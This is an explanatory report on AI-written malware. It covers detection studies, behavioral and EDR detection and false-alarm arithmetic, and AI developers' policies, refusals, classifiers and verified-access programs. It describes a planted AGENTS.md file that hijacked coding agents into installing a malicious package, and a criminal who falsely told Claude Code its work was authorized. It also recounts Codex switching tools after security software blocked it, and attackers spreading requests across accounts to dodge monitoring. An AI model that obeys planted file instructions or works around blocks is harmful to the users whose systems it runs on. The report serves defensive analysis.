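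The numbers then leveled off, averaging about 1,870 a month from March to August 2025 and about 1,760 a month over the next six months, even though AI models improved greatly over that time. Arctic Wolf warns that the monthly figures are incomplete. Attackers may also have become better at removing obvious traces, which would hide any growth from these rules.

Arctic Wolf's collection is tiny compared with all malware. Kaspersky detects 500,000 malicious files a day, so the whole collection equals roughly an hour of Kaspersky's detections. The testing organization AV-TEST counts a steady 7 million or so new malware samples a month, according to the email security company xorlab. By that count, Arctic Wolf found one file with signs of AI for every 4,000 new samples. The true share is probably higher, because the rules find only the obvious cases and AV-TEST may count many samples that Arctic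 Wolf never searched.

xorlab sees no surge in new malware and says that malware development was already accessible to beginners before AI. A steady total could still conceal a change in who, or what, writes the malware.

### What the 39% figure means

About 8,700 of Arctic Wolf's files, or about 39%, had no detections from signature-based antivirus when the company collected them. Another 16% were detected by at least 40 scanners, and the remaining 45% by between 1 and 39.

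The undetected 39% may include harmless files, which scanners shouldn't flag and which do end up in malware collections. Arctic Wolf takes the figure as a sign of new or evasive code. It calls all 22,331 files malware but describes manual analysis of only 92, and it doesn't explain how it confirmed that the undetected ones were malicious. If half of the undetected files were harmless, removing them would lower the figure from 39% to 24%.

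Other files were meant to be malicious but didn't work. Some crashed immediately because the model's code relied on a component that doesn't exist. Missing a file that can't run does no harm, but Arctic Wolf describes the broken files as a small subset, so they probably don't explain much of the 39%.

The figure also depends on when the scan took place. Antivirus companies may add a signature hours or days after a file first appears, and Arctic Wolf doesn't report how old the files were or scan them again later. A second scan a week later would have shown which files scanners were slow to recognize and which they still missed.

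A full security product may still stop a file that every scanner misses, and Arctic Wolf's product blocked most of the samples the company tested. Gridinsoft's *AI-Generated Malware Bypasses Microsoft Defender 8% of the Time* describes a 2025 test in which the malware got past Microsoft's product 8% of the time, far below 39%. Gridinsoft also sells antivirus software and presents the result as evidence that modern products still work.

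The two tests used different malware, so the difference between 39% and 8% doesn't measure how much a full product adds. An 8% failure rate also isn't necessarily low, because an attacker may be able to keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 8% chance of success, the attacker will need 12 or 13 attempts on average.

The most important missing number is how often the same scanners miss new malware written by people. *LLMalMorph*, a study of malware variants, includes detection rates for ten existing programs, but these were already well known. *LLMalMorph* (2025) and three other sources give figures that look comparable at first:

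| Files | What examined them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic Wolf's files with signs of AI, 2025–26 | Signature-based antivirus engines | 39% had no detections |
| Malware that WatchGuard's products caught in 2025 | WatchGuard's signatures | 23% evaded them |
| Recent programs that Google's CAMP flagged in 2012 | Four antivirus products | All four missed more than 60% |
| Ten known malware programs in *LLMalMorph* | VirusTotal engines | 59 to 83% of engines flagged each program |

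Antivirus companies had plenty of time to write signatures for the ten known programs, which include the Conti and Babuk ransomware. They would not have had that time with a new program, even one written by a human, so the difference between the first and last rows does not show that AI makes malware much harder to detect.

The 2012 result is closer to a fair comparison because it covers files that were new at the time, before language models could write usable code. Scanners missed an even larger share of them, though some were probably harmless. That test also used only four products, while some of Arctic Wolf's files had 40 or more detections. With more scanners, a given file is less likely to be missed by all of them.

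WatchGuard's 23% covers malware by any author, and it is probably too low because it excludes whatever the company's products missed.

No published study appears to have compared new AI-written and human-written files of the same type and age by scanning them with the same engines on the same day. The 39% figure shows that scanners often find nothing in this kind of file, but without such a comparison it can't show whether AI made the problem worse.

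### How detectors misjudge who wrote a program

That comparison also needs a reliable way to tell AI-written malware from the rest. Li, S and colleagues (2026) show how difficult this is in *MASCOT-Android*. They collected the source code of 1,093 Android malware projects from GitHub, dating from 2011 to January 2025, and ran two AI-writing detectors on the Java code.

The number of projects labeled as AI-assisted began to rise in 2017 and 2018, but this early rise is much more likely to come from detector errors than from real AI use. The researchers point out that language models made important advances in those years, including the first GPT model. However, malware authors couldn't use those early models to write working Android apps, and ChatGPT only appeared in 2022. The researchers also acknowledge that some labels from before 2018 are wrong.

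The detectors can also disagree about a single file. For one file from a 2024 location-tracking program, one detector gave a 99.9% probability that a model had written the code, while the other judged it mainly human-written with some traces of AI. The researchers conclude that the results may show overall trends but can't establish that AI helped write any particular program.

When AI-written malware is rare, even a fairly accurate detector can greatly overcount it. Suppose a collection contains 100,000 malicious files and a model wrote 2,000 of them. A detector that recognizes 80% of the AI-written files and mislabels 5% of the others would report 6,500 AI-written files, but only 1,600 of those would be correct. Rules that look for obvious traces, such as a chatbot's leftover citation markers, are likely to find too few.

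Some companies avoid the problem by giving examples without a total. Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026) reports that Kaspersky researchers named two cases of AI-assisted malware that August, FunkSec and the 2025 RevengeHotels campaign, in which attackers used models to write parts of the code that infected computers and downloaded more malware. The researchers expect AI to help attackers develop and adapt their tools faster.

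Kaspersky writes in the article's summary that models "are generating" substantial portions of malicious software, but in the text it says only that they are capable of it. It gives no number or share of AI-written files. Kaspersky, which sells security products, reports that they stopped 5.7 million web-based attacks in South Africa in the first half of 2026, but that total covers attacks of every kind, so it can't be used to estimate how many were AI-written. The article's first example, FunkSec, also accounts for most of the samples that Unit 42 found on customers' computers, so the two companies' evidence overlaps.

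Investigating each case is more reliable, but it takes much longer and the numbers are small. Sophos confirmed 34 of the 86 cases in which its staff already suspected AI, so the ratio doesn't give the share of all attacks that involve AI.

### Tests on files that researchers know are AI-written

Researchers can avoid having to work out whether AI wrote a file by having models write the test files. The largest of these tests, *MalGEN* (2025), used eight small open-weight models to produce 977 programs for Windows and Linux. VirusTotal scanned them with more than 75 antivirus engines, and 45.7% of the programs passed without any engine flagging them. On average, fewer than 5% of the engines flagged a given program.

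The 45.7% is close to Arctic Wolf's 39%, and here models certainly wrote the files, though the files may not all have been dangerous. The researchers counted a program as a success if the process produced a working executable, whether or not it could do serious harm. They argue that the programs' behavior was malicious because each combined several techniques that attackers use. But some of the most common techniques were collecting system information and looking through files, which harmless software also does.

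The programs also had no human-written counterparts. If people had written 977 new programs from the same descriptions, the engines might have missed a similar share.

Deep Instinct (2025) ran a much smaller demonstration in a webinar. A presenter used AI to create one malicious program, and 8 of 73 engines on VirusTotal flagged it. Thirteen flagged the presenter's version in another programming language. Deep Instinct's own scanner caught the first version, and the company argued from the VirusTotal result that 89% of security tools would have let the malware in. One file can't support that claim, especially one chosen by a company that sells a scanner that catches it.

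University researchers have also found uneven results. *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* (Roedig, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two earlier tests. In one, detection rates varied, and one EDR product missed every AI-generated tool. In the other, VirusTotal's engines missed malware the researchers had made one way but consistently detected malware they had made another way. A single detection rate for "AI-written malware" may therefore depend mainly on which samples the testers chose.

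*Fixing What You Broke* (Slubowski, 2025) compared three established analysis services, including VirusTotal, with AI models on the same AI-generated malware. The models did significantly better, and ChatGPT did best. The paper comes from SANS, which sells security training. The published summary gives no detection rates and doesn't mention harmless files, so it's unclear how many false alarms the models would raise. A model that called every file malicious would also do very well on a test made up entirely of malware.

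#### Whether new signatures can keep up

Existing signatures can miss a new file even if it would be easy to write a signature that catches the next version. Roedig and colleagues at University College Cork, who don't sell a security product, tested this with seven scripts that all stole files from a folder. Each new script got past the YARA rules that detected the earlier ones, until the researchers updated the rules.

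Roedig and colleagues required each new script to pass the current rules, so the result was partly built into the experiment and doesn't measure how often an ordinary new version would get through. An AI tool also wrote the rules, and the researchers think a person would probably have made them broader. They didn't test a commercial antivirus product. All seven scripts did show the same basic behavior when they ran.

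Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written scripts with real malware in *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*. The wording of the code often differed, but for the median script, both versions triggered 84.5% of the malicious events that either one triggered. In almost half of the comparisons, the events were identical. The study doesn't report how many of the scripts an antivirus scanner would have caught.

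*The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for signature-based detection. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 200 versions of a four-component program for less than a dollar each. For half of them, the researchers asked the model to make each version different from the last.

For three of the four components in that half, software that groups files by similarity couldn't place 88 to 93% of the versions in any group. But the code that connected the components stayed the same, and an ordinary text pattern could match it. One pattern was enough to match every version of two of the components, and the other two needed at most three patterns to match all 100 versions in either half.

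This is good evidence that files can look very different overall and still share something a signature can use. It is weaker evidence about how well signatures would detect the next version, because Hortea and colleagues chose the patterns after seeing all the versions and then tested them on the same versions. They excluded patterns made up only of standard programming terms, but they don't report testing the rest on a large collection of harmless programs.

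The experiment also created some of the shared text by requiring the components to fit together in a fixed way. An attacker who keeps the same design would probably leave similar text in each version, but another attacker's malware would contain different text. The researchers warn that signatures may work less well on programs without separate components.

MacDonald argues in *AI-Generated Webshells* that webshells, small programs that let an attacker control a web server, have less room to vary than some other malware. Every webshell has to receive the attacker's instructions and run them, and the programming language offers only a limited number of ways to do either. A rule that looks for the right combination of these methods can therefore match both a compact human-written webshell and a long, tidy AI-written one.

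MacDonald, who develops the free scanner that uses these rules, supports the argument with one example of each kind and does not measure a detection rate. MacDonald acknowledges that some webshells can avoid the basic rule and that the rule also matches some legitimate website plugins, so the scanner needs extra conditions to limit false alarms.

#### Whether retraining helps

Defenders can also retrain a classifier on AI-written malware instead of writing signatures for it, which might be worthwhile given the results in *MalGEN*. The researchers trained seven classifiers on records of how ordinary harmless and malicious programs behave. The classifiers caught 84 to 93% of ordinary malware they hadn't seen before, but only 63 to 76% of the AI-written programs.

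AI may not be responsible for the whole difference. The best classifier's precision, the share of its alerts that were correct, fell from 95% to 80%. If each test had equal numbers of harmless and malicious programs, the share of harmless programs it flagged must have risen from about 5% to 19%. AI-written malware can't make harmless programs look more suspicious, so something else probably changed between the tests, such as which harmless programs the researchers chose or how they recorded behavior.

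The researchers didn't retrain the classifiers, so it is unknown how much retraining would close the gap. Arctic Wolf says that retraining helps its own classifiers keep up with new variants, but it publishes no before-and-after results. Researchers could test this with the programs in *MalGEN* by retraining on the output of seven of the models and measuring detection on the output of the eighth, with a separate set of harmless programs to count false alarms. If detection improved only for the seven models in the training data, defenders would have to retrain whenever attackers switched to a new model.

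## Detecting what malware does instead of what it looks like

A language model can write the same malware in many ways, but every version has to do certain things on the victim's computer to be useful to an attacker. To steal passwords, it has to read them from where the computer stores them and send them to the attacker over a network connection. To keep running after a restart, it has to arrange for something to start it again. Behavioral detection looks for actions like these. Huntress, which recovered the one-off script from the June intrusion, calls them "the underlying actions that no LLM can hide", according to TechRadar's *Vibe coded threats shift again*.

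However, harmless programs do many of the same things as malware. Backup software starts by itself every morning, reads private files, packs them together and sends them to a remote server. Behavioral detection has to pick out a few harmful programs from many harmless ones that act similarly.

### Which behavior stays the same

When Roedig and colleagues ran the seven file-stealing scripts that had evaded their YARA rules, all seven opened the same private folder, packed its contents into an archive and connected to a server. The scripts used seven different programs to send the archive, but the connection appeared in the records every time. Two rules in Falco, a free monitoring tool for Linux, were enough to flag every script. One gave a warning when a program read the folder, and the other when a program connected to the server.

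This test was easy for the defender because the researchers knew the folder and the server's address before they wrote the rules. A real defender usually won't know the address. The researchers also didn't run any harmless programs, so the experiment can't show how often similar rules would flag a backup program.

Other evidence is less encouraging for behavioral detection. The behavior-based classifiers in *MalGEN* still caught fewer of the AI-written programs. Schipor and colleagues say the rare programming languages APT36 uses can also weaken behavioral rules, because programs written in them manage memory and call the operating system differently.

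Some malware behavior is incidental to the attack and can change when a model rewrites the program. A detection rule based on behavior the attack requires, such as reading stored passwords, should keep working much longer.

### From a recorded event to an investigation

Suppose one of the seven scripts runs on a company's server. A typical EDR product would handle it roughly as follows:

1. It records that the script opened a private folder, started a program that packs files and connected to an outside address. It also records which user and which program started each action.
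2. It links these events into one sequence. Falco can't do this within a single rule because it judges each event separately. The researchers linked the warnings themselves, which was easy because they came about a hundredth of a second apart.
3. It scores the sequence. The score might depend on how unusual the actions are for this server and user, and whether other computers in the company contact the same address.
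4. It responds according to the score. It may only keep the record, alert an analyst, or stop the script and disconnect the server from the network.
5. An analyst investigates the alert, works out how the script got there and checks other computers for the same activity.

The links between events can matter more than any single event. The security company Elastic describes a July 2026 case involving programs started by an AI coding agent. Over several days, records showed a growing number of these programs, along with tools that open a private route into a computer. Elastic warns that some alerts about such tools can be false alarms, because commercial VPN software also triggers them. Programs started by the agent then sent out credentials, opened routes into the computer and set themselves to start automatically, all within a short period. Elastic considers this sequence the important evidence.

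A sequence may also cross several systems, so defenders combine different records.

| Records | What defenders can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Which programs ran, what started them and what they changed | Devices that can't run the software, and thefts that happen entirely in the cloud |
| Network | Which machines communicated, with whom and how much data they sent | The contents of encrypted traffic, and traffic hidden within a trusted service |
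| Cloud | Who opened, shared or downloaded files and email | What happened on a person's own computer |
| Identity | Who logged in, from where and on which device | An attacker whose login looks normal |

In the June intrusion that SC Media summarized, the login with stolen credentials might have shown up in identity records, the AI-written script in endpoint records, and the upload in network records. But when the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report took email from cloud accounts, security software on the victims' own computers may have recorded very little.

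### A million program launches and ten attacks

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce far more false alarms than true alerts. Suppose a company's computers launch programs a million times a day and ten of those launches are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious launches and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will produce about ten true alerts and 1,000 false alarms a day, so only about one alert in 100 will be correct. If each alert takes an analyst five minutes, the company needs more than ten full-time analysts to read them all.

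Catching more malware hardly changes this. A detector that never missed a malicious launch would add one true alert every ten days, while lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would spare the analysts 900 false alarms every day.

The company could instead require two signals before raising an alert. If the second signal is as accurate as the first and independent of it, it would wrongly flag only 0.1% of the 1,000 false alarms, leaving about one a day. The company would still catch 98% of the malicious launches.

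That impressive result depends on independence. If the harmless programs that trigger the first signal are also more likely to trigger the second, many more false alarms remain:

| Share of first-signal false alarms that also trigger the second | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 | 91% |
| 1% | 10 | 49% |
| 20% | 200 | 5% |
| 50% | 500 | 2% |

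Real signals are rarely independent, because one harmless activity can trigger several rules for the same reason. Sophos found many examples in its week of telemetry from AI coding agents. Rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56% of the blocks, counted per machine, and rules against suspicious ways of running programs accounted for another 29%.

In one case, a Claude agent closed the user's browser, ran a script that read browser data, and listed the credentials stored in Windows. Sophos says this would be enough to bring in a human analyst, but it did not aim to label the agents' activity malicious. An agent fixing a login problem might do all three, so three alerts wouldn't be three separate pieces of evidence.

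In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download an installer from Python's official website. Sophos' software blocked the Windows tool it was using. After several more attempts, Codex switched to a different tool, and the software blocked that too. Defenders used to see such persistence as a sign of a human attacker, but harmless agents now routinely behave this way.

Signals from different kinds of records are more likely to be independent. An unfamiliar program reading passwords and a login from another country usually have different causes. But if an employee takes a new laptop on a business trip, the records could show an unfamiliar device, an unusual location and several new programs on the same morning.

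Analysts can also reduce the number of alerts by grouping related ones and exempting harmless programs that repeatedly set off false alarms. If 20 programs cause most of the 1,000 false alarms, exempting them would save a lot of work. But each exemption also makes it easier for attackers to avoid detection by using the exempted program.

### What happened when Arctic Wolf ran the malware

Arctic Wolf tested some of its AI-written samples against its own security products in an isolated laboratory. Its endpoint product blocked most of them before they ran, so those blocks were a success for static rather than behavioral detection.

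The evidence for behavioral detection comes from the samples that ran. Arctic Wolf's EDR product detected attempts to keep access to the computer and avoid security software, even when nothing in the records tied these actions directly to the original program. Its network sensor detected samples contacting attackers' servers or checking in to mine cryptocurrency. Another component blocked attempts to load a vulnerable driver (software with deep access to the computer) and to steal browser credentials.

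Arctic Wolf concludes that AI "does not remove the defender advantage". Its laboratory runs partly support this, because the AI-written malware left traces that existing products could detect. But Arctic Wolf doesn't say how many samples it ran, what share its products missed, or how often the same rules flag harmless software. The false-alarm rate matters because almost any detector can catch all the malware in a laboratory if it flags enough harmless software too.

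AI-written malware might even be easier to detect by its behavior. In an April 2026 interview, Marcus Hutchins of Expel said that when he used models as a moderately skilled attacker would, he got malware that relied on very common techniques, which security products are most likely to recognize. Newer models may make less obvious choices, but his finding fits Unit 42's report that existing products blocked the samples that reached its customers.

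### How current products do in independent tests

Independent testers can compare products under the same conditions, and some count false alarms. For its *Business Test Factsheet March-April 2026* (2026), AV-Comparatives tested business products with 200 malicious web addresses and 1,000 recent malware samples. Certified products must score at least 90% on the samples and cause no false alarms on common business software, according to its *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026).

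A product can miss 100 of the 1,000 samples and still meet the malware requirement. It also gets credit for stopping malware before, during or after it runs, so a high score doesn't show whether behavioral detection was responsible.

The requirement of no false alarms is strict, but it covers common software, which vendors find easiest to classify correctly. A detector could also meet it and still raise the 1,000 false alarms a day in the example. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless programs, a tester who tries 1,000 of them has a 37% chance of seeing no false alarms.

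AV-TEST examined 16 business products in the same two months, and Selinger (2026) calls the results impressive in *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies*. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2026) covers April to June and combines targeted attacks with threats then circulating online. It also rates how well each product handles legitimate software. The targeted attacks used well-established techniques, so the results may not apply to an attacker who uses unusual ones.

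Some tests follow a whole attack. AV-Comparatives' *Endpoint Prevention Response EPR Test 2025* (2025) put 12 products through 50 scenarios each. The attacker tried to gain a foothold, spread through the network, and reach the data or systems it was after. If a product didn't block one phase, the scenario moved on to the next. In the following year's edition, 11 of 14 products passed, according to AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026).

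The most detailed evidence on behavioral detection comes from a test in which AV-Comparatives turned off blocking and recorded what each product noticed during a 14-step attack. AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) distinguishes between an immediate alert and telemetry that an analyst would have to search. The testers also carried out harmless administrative work to see whether the products would raise needless alerts. Two of the certified products did very differently, as AV-Comparatives' report on Bitdefender and its report on G DATA show:

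| | Bitdefender | G DATA |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps that raised an alert | 11 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Attack steps visible in telemetry | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| First step that raised an alert | Step 2 | Step 7 |
| Harmless scenarios handled correctly | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Bitdefender's product raised more alerts but mishandled one of the harmless scenarios. This trade-off is expected, though five scenarios are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Either product might have stopped the attack at the first step if blocking had been turned on.

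AV-Comparatives says the gap between alerts and telemetry reflects "operational effort rather than detection capability". That is fair for a company whose analysts regularly search the telemetry, but without such analysts, an attack step that appears only there will probably go unnoticed.

These two products are also among the better ones. AV-Comparatives certified nine products in that round and named them (AV-Comparatives, 2026), but it doesn't publicly list products that failed. MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations use a similar step-by-step method, imitating the behavior of known attacker groups, and MITRE leaves comparing the products to readers.

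### Blocking scripts without recognizing them

A company can avoid some of these difficulties by limiting what programs may do, whether or not they look malicious. Application allowlisting is the strictest way to do this, but a company can also restrict only scripts. Arctic Wolf's endpoint product has a setting that stops scripts in several common languages from running.

Slopoly and the script from the June intrusion would both have been useless on a computer that blocked scripts, even though no signature existed for them and a model could have produced another version in minutes. Blocking scripts doesn't stop compiled programs, however, and many of APT36's programs were compiled.

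Administrators and programmers need scripts every day, so a complete ban suits only some computers, such as an accountant's, which may never need to run a script. On a server that runs scheduled scripts, the company could approve those and block the rest, but it would again have to keep a list up to date.

### Intrusions without malware

Better malware detection doesn't help much if the attacker hardly uses malware. Schipor and colleagues say that up to 84% of modern attacks use legitimate tools already present on the victim's computers, so many of the actions defenders see come from programs that administrators also use. An attacker can use both these tools and malware, so the figure is not the share of attacks that involve no malware.

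An attacker with a stolen password can log in as an employee. Reading that employee's email looks like ordinary work, except perhaps for the time, place or amount. Defenders have to judge whether the activity is normal for that employee, and they will sometimes mistake someone who is working late or has just changed jobs for an attacker.

Attackers don't always need advanced methods to do serious damage. The Iran-linked hackers who broke into the medical device maker Stryker in March 2026 did not need a sophisticated attack on a previously unknown software flaw, according to AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up When It Matters* (2026).

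Many organizations have no behavioral detection. Aaron Walton, an analyst at Expel, says AI-written malware may work well enough where nobody has set up detection. Even a company with good EDR on its computers may have routers, cameras and other devices that can't run it. Roedig and colleagues point out that such devices have little computing power and rely on static detection. They think these devices need simpler forms of behavioral monitoring.

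### When a trusted AI agent does the attacker's work

Huntress says no language model can hide an attack's underlying actions, but an attacker may not need to hide them if a trusted program performs them. Many people now use AI agents that follow plain-language instructions to read files, install software and run programs. An attacker who can instruct such an agent may not have to write any malware. Walton has already seen attackers install an AI agent called OpenClaw on victims' systems and use it to run commands.

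*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes an attempt to hijack an AI agent that was already on the victim's computer. In a customer's Downloads folder, the company Forever Security found a text file with instructions for an AI coding agent to install a malicious software package. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it couldn't determine how the file got there. In its own tests, similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code.

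This seems to weaken behavioral rules as well as signatures, because the malicious actions would come from a program that the user installed and regularly uses. But security software can still detect the actions. Sophos' rules blocked agents that read stored passwords or tried to start programs automatically, regardless of who had given the instructions. In Forever Security's case, the package was already known to be malicious, so even a signature could have caught it.

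The greater danger is that a smaller share of alerts will be true. If agents doubled the false-alarm rate in the earlier example to 0.2%, the company would have 2,000 false alarms a day and the same ten true alerts. Sophos says the shift is not large yet but the trend is clear. However, its one week of telemetry is too little to establish a trend, and Sophos calls the data a first pass.

Security vendors could respond by exempting well-known agents from their rules, which makes sense in some cases. Sophos has narrowed a rule from more than five years ago that was meant to catch attackers disguising their commands, because agents format commands in a similar way. But if a vendor let agents read stored passwords freely, anyone who took over an agent could read them too. Sophos would keep blocking such actions, which are risky whoever performs them. Companies can also decide in advance what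 their agents may do, so that an agent reading passwords breaks a rule even if its instructions were harmless.

### Detection after the harm has begun

A program has to do something before anyone can detect its behavior, and by then it may have done damage. The delay matters more in some attacks than in others. If security software stops ransomware after it has encrypted 20 files, the company can restore them from a backup, but a backup can't undo the theft of files that have already left the network.

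Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but leaves less time to stop an attack. Reading a private folder is weak evidence of theft, and packing its contents into an archive is only slightly stronger. In Roedig and colleagues' experiment, the script completed the suspicious sequence only when it connected to the server, just as the theft was beginning. A company that waited for all three events would have had almost no time to react.

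Security software can gain time by responding in stages. After the first two events, it might hold back an unfamiliar program's network connection and ask for approval, while letting the program continue its other work. This would delay a harmless backup, but that is less disruptive than shutting down the server. For a folder that almost nobody should open, blocking at the first event may be worth the occasional mistake.

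### What small organizations can do

A small business gets fewer alerts but usually has nobody to read them. With 10,000 program launches a day and the same rates as before, it would get about ten false alarms a day and one true alert every ten days, or about 100 false alarms for each real attack. An office manager who tried to check every alert would probably stop.

Protections that don't need daily attention are therefore a sensible place to start. AV-Comparatives suggests that those built into Windows can offer a more practical balance between security and usability. Its examples are attack surface reduction rules, which block certain risky actions such as an Office document starting another program, and controlled folder access, which lets only trusted programs change files in protected folders. Controlled folder access can stop unfamiliar ransomware from encrypting documents, but it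 doesn't stop a thief from reading them.

Requiring a second proof of identity at login makes a stolen password less useful, including in attacks that involve no malware. A small business can also block scripts on computers that don't need them, avoid giving employees administrator rights, and keep a backup that an intruder on the network can't delete. David advises employees who use AI agents never to start one in the Downloads folder or any other folder they don't control.

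For alerts that need human judgment, a business can pay for managed detection and response, a service in which another company's analysts watch its systems. Arctic Wolf and Huntress sell this service, so they have a reason to recommend behavioral detection. Still, sharing analysts with other customers is probably the only way a firm of 20 people can have someone watching at night. Before signing up, the firm should ask whether the analysts may disconnect a computer immediately or must first reach someone at the firm.

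## What model developers can forbid, notice and stop

Security software can act only once a malicious program exists. The company that runs an AI model can sometimes act earlier, when a customer asks for the code, and may have months of that customer's previous requests. It usually can't see what happens to the program afterward.

### What the rules forbid

Anthropic has the most detailed rules of the three largest American developers. Its *Usage Policy* prohibits customers from creating or distributing malware, and from bypassing endpoint protection without authorization. It allows legal security research, testing and tool development on systems that the customer owns or has permission to test. A tester may therefore write a malicious program for their own laboratory.

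OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, ban "malicious or abusive cyber activity" against other people's systems but don't contain the word "malware". OpenAI tells customers with special access for security work that even ordinary security tasks count as abuse if the person has malicious intent, lacks authorization or exceeds it.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans generating or distributing content that facilitates malware. Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. These exceptions could cover a lot of security research, but the policy doesn't define authorized testing, so researchers can't be sure in advance whether their work qualifies.

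All three companies forbid what APT36 did. Their rules differ mainly in how clearly they tell a legitimate researcher what is allowed.

### Why defenders need malware too

An antivirus company needs malicious samples to write signatures and train classifiers, and it must run some of them to test its product. Arctic Wolf did this with AI-written samples in its laboratory. Companies also hire authorized testers to attack their systems and try to get past the security software, to find out whether a real attacker could.

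Attackers run the same tests for a different reason. Someone trying to improve a security product might run a loop much like GTG-20006's, changing a sample whenever the product detected it. The important differences are whether the target's owner agreed and whether a sample that gets through goes to the product's developer or to a victim, and nobody can learn either from the code.

A customer's stated purpose does little to help a developer tell malicious requests from legitimate ones. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organizations. The criminal's standing instructions to the agent included a false claim that the work was authorized security testing. A model has to accept some claims like this to be useful to real testers, but if it accepted all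 of them, it would help almost anyone.

### Refusals and classifiers

The simplest control is to train the model to refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures for a set of requests involving advanced attack techniques:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate filters, for verified defenders | 2.0% |
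| GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for security specialists | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference, so the model's own training was enough to stop nearly all of these requests. But OpenAI published the figures to show how much more the specialist model would do for defenders. A model that completes 1.5% of such requests refuses legitimate testers along with attackers. The figures don't show how often an attacker could get help by disguising the purpose of a request.

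Developers add classifiers, which are separate automated systems that screen customers' requests or the model's output. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided blocked activity into two groups. Anthropic blocked work with almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware, even for verified security professionals. It blocked riskier dual-use work by default, but verified professionals could apply to do it.

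A developer doesn't always have to refuse outright. Early in 2026, OpenAI sent some flagged requests to an older model instead, according to its *Cyber Safety*.

A classifier can catch a harmful request that the model would have answered, but like the model, it has difficulty recognizing one that looks innocent, such as the request built into HONESTCUE.

### Why the pattern matters more than the request

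Suppose a customer asks a coding assistant for four things in one week:

1. A function that packs a folder into a single file.
2. A function that uploads the file to a server.
3. A way to start the program every morning.
4. Help with an antivirus product that keeps flagging the program.

The developer of a small backup program might ask for all four, since antivirus products wrongly flag new software with few users. But that explanation is no longer very believable if the same account returns every day with the same antivirus problem, gives the program a different company's name each time, and also asks which officials work at a foreign ministry, even though no single request would justify a ban.

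Developers therefore also review an account's activity over time. If an account's recent activity looks risky enough, OpenAI temporarily runs extra checks on every request from it. Activity in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, can also trigger checks in ChatGPT. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, Google scans traffic from software that uses its models and has people review projects that remain suspicious.

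These reviews are harder when the customer is another company whose own users send the requests. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* asks such companies to give each user a separate identifier. OpenAI can then suspend one user for suspicious activity, but without identifiers it may suspend the whole organization. For customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests.

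An attacker can avoid leaving a pattern in one place by spreading the work across several accounts or developers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages. If one company received the first two requests in the example and another received the last two, neither would have much reason for concern.

### Bans and shared findings

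A ban stops future requests but doesn't affect malware that already exists. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking developer whose malware appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating the code. Even a ban on the same day could have come too late to stop that file, but it could still have prevented the next version, which an attacker who relies on disposable malware always needs.

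Occasionally a developer can ban someone before they make any requests. In October 2024, a North Korean group opened four Claude accounts using internet addresses that Google and the security company Silent Push had already linked to it. Anthropic's automated system banned two of the accounts immediately, and the group abandoned the others without sending a prompt. But the group's wider campaign continued, producing new malware and, according to outside researchers, compromising more than 140 victims.

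AI developers can also pass information to security teams. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that an attacker asked Gemini for help with a script containing the attacker's server addresses and encryption keys, and that these details helped disrupt more of the campaign.

In line with the Pyramid of Pain, a description of how an attacker works is more useful to share than the hash of a disposable file.

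### Verified access for defenders

All three developers give some security professionals access to models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and OpenAI's Daybreak program has two, called Blue and Red. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives selected organizations early access to a specialized model.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
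|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Individuals in the lowest tier, organizations in any | Individuals in Blue, organizations in either | Vetted organizations |
| Malware analysis | Lowest tier and above | Blue and above | Yes, for defense or academic research |
| Authorized attacks on a company's own systems | Second tier and above | Red | Yes |
| Work for outside customers | Needs separate approval | Not under these tiers | Only internal security teams may use the model |

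By verifying customers, a developer learns who they are and what job they do, which a classifier can't work out from a request. The developer still doesn't know whether an approved employee will misuse the access or whether someone has stolen the account. A stolen account with fewer restrictions would also be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one, so the developers require better security. Anthropic requires approved organizations to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will require logins that resist phishing even in the lowest tier. Most participants must also let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse.

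Approval doesn't lift every restriction. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says most verified defenders could analyze malware and write detections, but safeguards still blocked work on stealth, persistence and malware deployment. Someone testing whether an EDR product detects these activities would have needed a more permissive model. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, also keep their standard safeguards in Blue. Because individuals can't apply for Red, an independent researcher gets no extra freedom with either model.

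### What 832 banned accounts can show

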